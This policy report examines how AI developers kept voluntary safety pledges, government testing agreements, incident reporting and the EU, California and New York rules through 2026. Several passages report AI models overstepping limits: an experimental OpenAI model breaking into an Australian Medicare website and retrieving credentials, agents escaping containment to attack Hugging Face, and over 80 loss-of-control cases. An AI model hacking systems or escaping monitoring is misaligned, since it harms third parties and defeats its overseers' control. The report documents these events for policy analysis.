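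On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed class of paying users. They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement, largely in public. Amodei published his proposal on 12 September, and Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it the same day. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their central claim, that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

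They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption. Their case depends on whether several public statements of support amount to an agreement. If a court decided that the statements did, clauses that tie one company's restraint to its rivals' might also look suspicious, because such clauses are public offers to hold back if others do.

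Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) had already cited Anthropic's request for official guidance on which kinds of cooperation the law permits. Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant one to such powerful companies. The Federal Trade Commission shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that in his personal opinion "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of firms that seek both regulation and an exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, feared that the largest companies would write the rules for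 everyone else.

Many people who consider a waiver unnecessary are talking about a different activity from the one Amodei most needs permission for. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, and Jonathan Kanter, a former head, who both think existing law leaves room for cooperation on safety. Under a 2014 policy statement, officials already accept that companies may share technical information about cyber threats, but the statement doesn't settle whether they may agree on how fast to develop models or when to release them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considers whether existing law can deal with this harder case, in which rivals agree to slow the release of new capabilities, or whether regulators need to issue clearer guidance.

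Felstead thought the cleanest solution was a statute requiring developers to stop at set thresholds, because companies that obey the law are not conspiring. He also thought it the least likely solution in the near term. In his November essay, Amodei asks for similar legislation that would let regulators block a model's training or release if they judged the risk unacceptable.

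## Giving government testers access and reporting incidents

Unlike a pause pledge, a promise to let a government test models before release is fairly easy to check, because the testers know whether and when they received the model. A promise to report incidents is harder to check, because a government that never learned of an incident won't notice that the report is missing. In both cases, the public depends on what officials and companies choose to disclose.

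### What companies agreed at Bletchley Park

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would offer British researchers early access to new models (New Statesman, *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*, 2023). At the Bletchley Park summit on 2 November, those three and seven other companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI, joined ten countries and the European Union in a statement on testing, which is separate from the Bletchley Declaration.

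According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models and acknowledged that tests should take place both before and after deployment. No company promised to give a particular model to a named institute by a set date, so the statement is closer to a general principle than a specific commitment.

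British officials described the outcome in stronger terms. The UK government announced in a press release that countries and companies had "agreed a ground-breaking plan" on testing. In the chair's summary of the summit, the UK government (2023) wrote that they had "agreed to state-led testing" of the next models before release. A week later, a minister told Parliament that Britain had "welcomed commitments from companies" to let its new AI Safety Institute test frontier models before deployment (Parallel Parliament, 2023).

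The statement also made governments responsible for ensuring outside evaluations of models "developed within their countries". Most of the ten companies are American, so on a literal reading the US government was responsible for evaluations of their models. Britain had the clearest claim to oversee evaluations of models from Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

### The access Britain received

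Politico reported in 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared their models with the British institute before deployment, and that only Google DeepMind had. The AI Safety Newsletter, which summarised the story, said that Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available language model, without giving the institute any time to test it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

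Clark's reply has some force, since the institute was only months old and still had to build its tests. But ministers had presented the matter as settled, and by their account three companies had failed to do what they agreed. The text did not oblige any of them to give Britain a model, so by its terms none had broken a promise.

By 2026 Britain was getting much more access. OpenAI said in a Future of Life Institute survey that it had given the British and American institutes early access to GPT-5.5, including the final release candidate and earlier checkpoints, which are versions saved during development. The British testers also got prototype safeguards and unpublished details of how OpenAI's monitoring works. Anthropic named the British institute, by then called the AI Security Institute, as an outside tester of its model's hacking ability.

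This access may not last. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that the British institute would not get to test new models from either company. Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. If the reports are right, Britain has little to hold the companies to, since the Bletchley statement is no more specific than it was in 2023.

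### Signed agreements with the American institute

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced individual agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. In the study by Wang and colleagues, these agreements earned each company its point for sharing information with government. The Trump administration later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The administration also renegotiated both agreements to reflect its own priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

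On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements let government staff evaluate models before and after public release, including in classified settings. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. This matters because when a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, testers learn little about what it could do for someone who got past the refusal.

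CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models. This is the best evidence that companies honour testing agreements, but to work out a compliance rate, outsiders would also need to know how many different models were evaluated and how many the companies should have submitted. NIST's announcement doesn't specify how long testers get, which releases are covered, or what a company must do if the results are bad.

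The government's role in testing is also uncertain. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, CAISI had no permanent legal standing because Congress had not passed any of the bills that would grant it. Its previous director, Collin Burns, left after four days, reportedly after White House officials became concerned about Burns's ties to Anthropic.

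### What the testers may publish

OpenAI's survey answers are unusually detailed about what outside evaluators may publish. Evaluators can freely publish tests they run on a model after its release, but anything they learn before release is covered by a confidentiality agreement or needs OpenAI's approval. OpenAI also has the final say on what goes into its system cards. METR published its findings under these terms and wrote that OpenAI's review had not changed METR's conclusions.

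Some findings stay private because the testers want them to. OpenAI cites certain tests by CAISI and the British institute as examples. Governments have good reason to withhold details of how a model helps with a weapon, but the same secrecy would hide a cursory test or a warning the company ignored.

Google DeepMind named three private groups that had tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Meta named eight that had tested its model. Neither named a government institute, although Google gave its three only as examples. Z.ai had commissioned no outside tests before release.

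The survey also shows that testing a model before release does not ensure that it is tested before the company uses it internally. OpenAI's outside tests finished only after many teams at the company were using the model, and the Future of Life Institute urges it to finish such tests before that use begins. The incidents of 2026 showed that a model could do harm before its release.

### Voluntary tests and compulsory orders

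In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set out a more specific arrangement. It told officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. An earlier draft allowed 90 days for access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The order rules out any mandatory licence.

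"Up to" thirty days is a maximum, so a company that gave the testers a single day might still comply. Whether a model qualifies depends on a classified benchmark of its hacking ability. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) pointed out that the order sets no deadlines for the government's replies and leaves developers little room to challenge its decisions.

Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) reported that the White House had finalised the framework by early August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished in September. Officials could check whether a developer had kept to the framework, but the public could not, because it did not know the terms.

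The government can also issue compulsory orders. The Future of Life Institute reports that when Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5 in June, the Commerce Department ordered it suspended within days, under an export-control directive that cited national security. OpenAI's Sol model later faced similar restrictions. Anthropic's testing agreement with CAISI, which is part of the same department, did not protect it from the order. After that, any developer had a strong reason to cooperate with the department's testers, whether or not it had signed an agreement.

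### Promises to share information about dangers

The members of the Frontier Model Forum later signed an agreement that set more concrete terms for part of the 2023 White House promise on sharing information. The agreement covers weaknesses in models, threats from people trying to misuse them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. In February 2026 the forum announced that its members had shared such information, but it didn't say which members had or what kinds of incident they had reported.

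Promises to tell governments vary more. The table summarises the written policies that the Future of Life Institute recorded in its July 2026 index.

| Company | Policy on telling authorities |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reports serious incidents by the deadlines set in law |
| Google DeepMind | "Aims to share" information about a model that poses a serious, unreduced risk to the public |
| Meta | Shares summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, "as appropriate" |
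| OpenAI | No written requirement to notify any outside body |
| xAI, Mistral | The institute found no policy |

OpenAI's answer covers only a model that crosses the company's own threshold for unacceptable risk. The survey didn't ask about incidents such as an agent breaking into a website. Laws also require companies to report some serious incidents, whatever their own policies. Still, a company that had no rule for notifying anyone about its most dangerous models probably had not planned carefully for lesser emergencies.

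### The breach of an Australian government website

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it never intended to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. According to a later company statement reported in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), one task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figures and gained unauthorised access to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone's medical records were accessed.

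Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament. All dates are in Australian time.

| Date, 2026 | Event | Days since breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The model enters the Medicare website | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally by this date | 54 |
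| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the site | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces it | 97 |

Press reports counted 84 days between the breach and the email, using the American date of the breach, 18 June. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI apparently didn't know what its model had done. It found out only because the Hugging Face attack in July led it to review older activity. A firm promise to report incidents quickly could have removed only the last four weeks of the delay. Shortening the first eight would have required better monitoring, and OpenAI says its monitoring has since improved enough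 to catch such behaviour.

The email that finally arrived seems to have contained an error. OpenAI wrote that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but in the later statement it listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. That statement also covers activity affecting three other Australian public bodies, though in at least one of those cases the model seems to have obtained only public material.

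OpenAI had sent the email to an address where the public reports security problems. The agency checked that inbox once a day and it attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The government therefore caused some of the delay. Albanese nevertheless called the way OpenAI notified the government "unacceptable", as Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reported, and said that an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. Sam Altman conceded that the company's protocols had not been good enough, and OpenAI later apologised.

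It is hard to call the delay a breach of a voluntary commitment. The White House promise to work towards sharing information had no deadline, and neither it nor the Bletchley statement specified whom a developer should contact when its model breaks into a foreign government's computers. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reported that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had also disclosed similar incidents months late.

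### OpenAI's deadlines for disclosure

On 16 September, six days after emailing Services Australia, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out its own rules for disclosing "misalignment", meaning behaviour that conflicts with a model's instructions, goals or safety limits. The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models* quotes OpenAI admitting that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". OpenAI published six reports of past incidents with the rules, but none of them covered the Australian breach.

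Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks for these reports. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, including those that affect outsiders, go on a slow track with no fixed timetable. The Hugging Face attack would have gone on this track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

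The deadlines therefore apply to the cases that matter least to other people. OpenAI has a sound reason to delay publishing some of the others, because criminals could exploit a weakness before its owner fixes it, but this doesn't justify a delay in telling the owner. If OpenAI had a separate deadline for privately notifying victims, counted from the day it discovers an incident, the four-week wait in Australia would have been a clear breach. OpenAI has said it is also working on ways to report incidents to the US government.

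### Signed agreements against summit statements

On the available evidence, companies keep signed agreements with a technical institute better than summit pledges. Three of the four companies in the 2024 reports had not given Britain access to their models before release, while CAISI completed more than 40 evaluations in under two years. Meta, a partial comparison, joined the Bletchley statement but was not among the five companies with CAISI agreements in May 2026, and it named only private testers in its survey answers.

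The comparison makes the agreements look more effective than they are, though. Developers that sign are probably the ones already willing to be tested, and CAISI's staff work for the developers' home government, in a department that can halt a release. Britain had neither advantage with the American companies, yet by 2026 it was getting detailed access to OpenAI's models. Its institute's growing expertise may explain some of that access, because OpenAI values outside testers as "an additional layer of validation" and a company gains little from testers who can't find anything new.

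A signed agreement can also give a developer a contact who recognises the importance of a message. Australia already had an AI Safety Institute, but OpenAI wrote to another agency's public inbox, and the institute heard about the message nine days later.

CAISI could settle much of the uncertainty about compliance, without revealing any test results, by publishing the name of each released model it had tested, the date it received the model and the release date. Anyone could then compare that list with the companies' announcements and see which models were released without CAISI testing.

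## The EU code of practice and laws that bind companies to their own promises

No government can fine a company for breaking its Seoul promise to publish a safety framework, but the European Union, California and New York have since attached penalties to similar texts. In Europe, legislators wrote the duties, and a company may sign a voluntary code to show that it meets them. In the two American states, the company writes its own safety framework, and the law penalises departures from it. Vague wording therefore protects a company much better in California than in Europe.

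### What the European code asks of signatories

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training. Developers of the most advanced models must also report serious incidents and assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm.

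The Act states these duties briefly, so independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to spell them out. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, later confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*.

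Signing the code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, signatories benefit from "increased trust", while other developers must show compliance in some other way. The Act also requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine. A signatory that departs from the code doesn't automatically break the law, because the Commission enforces the Act's duties rather than the code, but it loses its easiest way to show that it complies with the Act.

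The code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. For a new model, its ten commitments work roughly like this:

1. The developer writes a safety framework and gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.
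2. It identifies the model's systemic risks, always considering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
3. It tests the model, normally with help from independent evaluators, and compares the results with risk levels that it defined in advance.
4. It goes ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Otherwise it adds safeguards, or restricts or withholds the model.
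5. It sends the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards before putting the model on the market.
6. After release, it watches for serious incidents and reports them.

The fourth step resembles the halt clause in the Seoul text. The company again decides how much risk is acceptable, but officials with legal powers can read its reasoning. In the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories also accept that they will often have to use methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A developer would therefore struggle to justify an easy test just because its own framework allowed one.

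Only officials can verify most compliance with the code. It asks companies to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so the public may never learn whether a signatory has a framework. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the code leaves some questions unanswered, including the criteria for reporting serious incidents.

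The deadlines for those reports are precise. They run from the day the company becomes aware that its model was, or probably was, involved.

| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

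According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary of the rules, the company must then send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

These limits are much tighter than anything in the voluntary texts. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach after recording it internally. Under the five-day limit, the report would have been due more than three weeks earlier. The limit probably would not have applied, though, because OpenAI never meant to release that model, and the Act's duties concern models that companies put on the European market. Even if it had, the report would have gone to the AI Office, which has no duty to tell an Australian agency.

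### Who signed and why

The code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to the European Commission. Within days of the code's publication, Mistral and OpenAI announced that they would sign. Anthropic said that the code advanced principles it already supported, such as transparency and safety. Google signed but warned that the Act and the code could slow Europe's development of AI and expose trade secrets.

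Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter, calling the rest harmful to innovation and the copyright chapter overreach. The large Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list of signatories.

Meta and xAI still have the same legal duties under the Act. xAI must show by other means that it meets the requirements on transparency and copyright, and Meta must do so for all the requirements the code covers. But they avoided a detailed public text that officials and critics could measure them against. Most of the companies that signed the safety chapter had already published frameworks, so the code probably changed less for them than it would have for Meta. Mistral is the main exception, since it had broken its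 Seoul promise to publish a framework.

### How the Commission has used its powers

The duties on developers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes this as a grace period in which developers could work with the AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

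The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a package called the AI Omnibus. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027, or until August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the package also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026. The package did not change the date when enforcement against developers of general-purpose models starts.

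OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face weeks before that date. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the attack from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai). The unit that would have to evaluate such models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

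On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. The first asked developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The second went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor joined the AI Office's informal talks. The requests are legally binding and companies can be fined for misleading answers, but they come before any formal finding of a breach.

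The second set gives some evidence of what a legal duty achieves without enforcement. More than 30 developers had not published the summary a year after the requirement took effect. Some may not have been late, because the Act gives developers until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. But silence in the informal talks suggests that many were waiting to see whether anyone would ask.

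Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, the non-profit that graded companies' frameworks in 2025, expected the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) also reports a reason for the Commission to hesitate. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay a high price.

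### California's and New York's laws

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, partly because its strict requirements might have burdened the state's AI companies. On 29 September 2025 he signed a more modest bill, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest duties fall on developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million. The act also protects whistleblowers, according to Mondaq's *Charting The Future Of AI Governance*.

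The central clause requires such a company to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, uses outside assessors, secures unreleased model weights and handles risks from using models internally. The company chooses the content under each heading. If it changes the framework materially, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation.

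New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act works in much the same way. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it to resemble California's law. The table compares the two state laws with the European rules.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must follow | The Act's duties, by way of the code or otherwise | Its own published framework | Its own published framework |
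| First report of an incident | 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Enforcer | The Commission's AI Office | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3 percent of turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
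| Penalties available from | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The reporting deadlines are short, but California's definition of a "critical safety incident" is narrow. Stolen weights or a loss of control count only if someone dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI therefore probably had no duty to report the Medicare breach, in which nobody was hurt. Its agents' attack on Hugging Face is harder to classify, because the agents had escaped from an environment meant to contain them.

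Companies report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, which must publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027. Until then the public can't tell how many incidents companies have reported, or whether they met the 15-day limit.

A court ruling could weaken all these laws. SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, is challenging another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. It argues that the requirement violates its right to free speech. A judge refused to suspend the law, and the company appealed. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports lawyers' fears that a broad ruling for the company could also undermine SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois. A ruling on SpaceXAI's narrower claim, that the law takes its trade secrets, would threaten those laws less.

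### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Sam Altman said was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI treats a model at that level as capable enough to help cause significant damage through hacking.

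The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had graded companies on their Seoul promises, pointed out that the framework called for special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group saw no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place before release. If they were missing, OpenAI had departed from its own framework, which the law forbids.

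OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only when a high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the model's safety report. OpenAI believed the model lacked such autonomy, based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this.

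The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already been the best in the world at completing long tasks unaided, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, didn't find the same documents ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

OpenAI has the weaker argument on procedure. A company may narrow its framework under SB 53, but it is supposed to publish the revised version with reasons, and OpenAI explained its reading in a document about a single model. Whether it broke the law depends on what the framework's original wording required, which no court has considered. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought the allegation especially embarrassing because the law asks companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan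 of your choice" and be honest about it.

### The suits of November 2026

The Hugging Face attack led to a much larger case. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, missed signs in earlier weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored and contained its models while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The state also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

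In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major developer had found. He also described what OpenAI had done since July, including publishing technical reports and strengthening its safeguards. The state accuses the company of answering its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the 80 cases are OpenAI's own count and not confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

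The case is close to what SB 53 was meant to address, but the state brought its two claims under older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance. The unfair competition law covers unlawful practices as well as deceptive ones, so the state could still cite a breach of SB 53. The older laws also give the state more useful remedies. It wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and make the company give up profits, whereas SB 53 mainly provides for fines.

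The fines requested would be small. The state asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 admitted cases once, against both of the named OpenAI bodies, the total would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of customers misled, and reach a much larger sum. The orders and the loss of profits would probably still matter more.

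Four advocacy groups had sued several developers a few days earlier under the same unfair competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. It relies heavily on the companies' warnings, such as Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". The plaintiffs argue that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems, and that they should be stopped. The plaintiffs could not have sued under SB 53, because only the attorney general can.

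### Whether legal force makes promises firmer or vaguer

Supporters of laws like SB 53 expect companies to keep promises more often when breaking them costs money. Others fear that companies will respond by promising less. Suppose Alder, the imaginary developer, is writing its framework for California. It could promise that two outside laboratories will test every model for help with biological weapons before release, or only that it will "seek outside input as appropriate". Under the first wording, skipping the tests once would expose Alder to a penalty and a lawsuit in which the state can demand internal records, while under the second it would risk almost nothing.

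The fine alone is too small to cause either effect. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, just large enough to fall under the strictest rules, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. Both predictions therefore depend on the other consequences of a breach, such as bad publicity, the exposure of internal documents and further lawsuits.

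The EU's rules give companies less reason to be vague than California's law does. A signatory to the code with an empty framework would still have to satisfy the AI Office that it had met the Act's duties, and the code requires signatories to define measurable risk levels. California's law requires a company to address each listed topic but lets it decide how firmly to commit. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's defence relied on the ambiguity of its own text, which shows how loose wording can help a company.

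Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had all loosened their frameworks by April 2025, before the final European code and SB 53, so the timing doesn't support the idea that the laws caused most of the weakening. Zhu's figures on revisions can't settle the question either, because they combine changes from before and after the laws.

Two later cases fit somewhat better with the fear that companies will make vaguer promises if the law binds them to what they promise. In one, xAI removed the capability thresholds from its draft framework about three weeks after signing the code's safety chapter. But Grok 4 had already exceeded those thresholds, so xAI had a reason to drop them regardless of the law.

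In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. The policy still contained the pledge to pause, which Anthropic removed two months later. Nothing suggests that it did so out of fear of SB 53. Still, a company with two documents can promise the state only what the law requires and put its more ambitious promises in the voluntary one, where a breach is harder to punish. The ban on misleading statements may limit this, but no court has decided how far it reaches.

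There is less evidence that legal force makes companies keep their promises. SB 53 stops large developers from quietly withdrawing their frameworks, which is an improvement on the Seoul text. But most of the companies SB 53 covers had already published a framework, and the number of Seoul signatories with frameworks has not risen since the law took effect.

If courts accept ambiguity in a safety framework as a defence, every developer will have a reason to write its framework vaguely. Judges often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. If they treated safety frameworks the same way, a developer would be safer writing exactly what it meant.

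## The 2026 White House accord

On 29 September 2026, seven weeks before California sued OpenAI, six companies made new promises to the federal government. The promises fit on one page, and no statute required them. President Trump signed the document at the White House with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* gives its full title as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

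### Who wrote it and who stayed out

Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traces the idea to a conversation Zuckerberg had at a state dinner the week before. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, adds that Zuckerberg sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson at the dinner and circulated a draft before the White House lunch where the executives agreed to it. Huang gathered support among the guests. Two people told Politico that Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text.

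Officials approached the companies in 2023, but a company wrote the text of the 2026 accord. The accord therefore began closer to an industry's own code than to the negotiated agreements that Harrison considers most like regulation.

Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed. Both companies had signed the 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul commitments. They will still benefit if the accord holds off stricter rules.

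### The four layers

The signatories commit to four "layers of controls and audits". In the wording that Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes, each company will:

1. implement "robust internal controls" to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways"
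2. "empower an internal team" to ensure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems
3. work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls work
4. designate an "independent committee of the board of directors" to oversee all this and receive the reports

Large American companies check their accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and a board committee. But an outside firm that audits a listed company must register with a regulator, apply published standards, obey independence rules and give an opinion that shareholders can read. The accord has the same structure but none of these requirements.

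**Internal controls.** Nothing defines what makes a company's controls "robust". Londono of the Cato Institute, who broadly supports the accord, asks which agency or document would decide. The clause on hacking is much more specific. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it follows disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached systems outside their test environments. If a model does this again, the company's controls will have failed, but the company could still argue that it kept its promise because it had controls meant to prevent break-ins.

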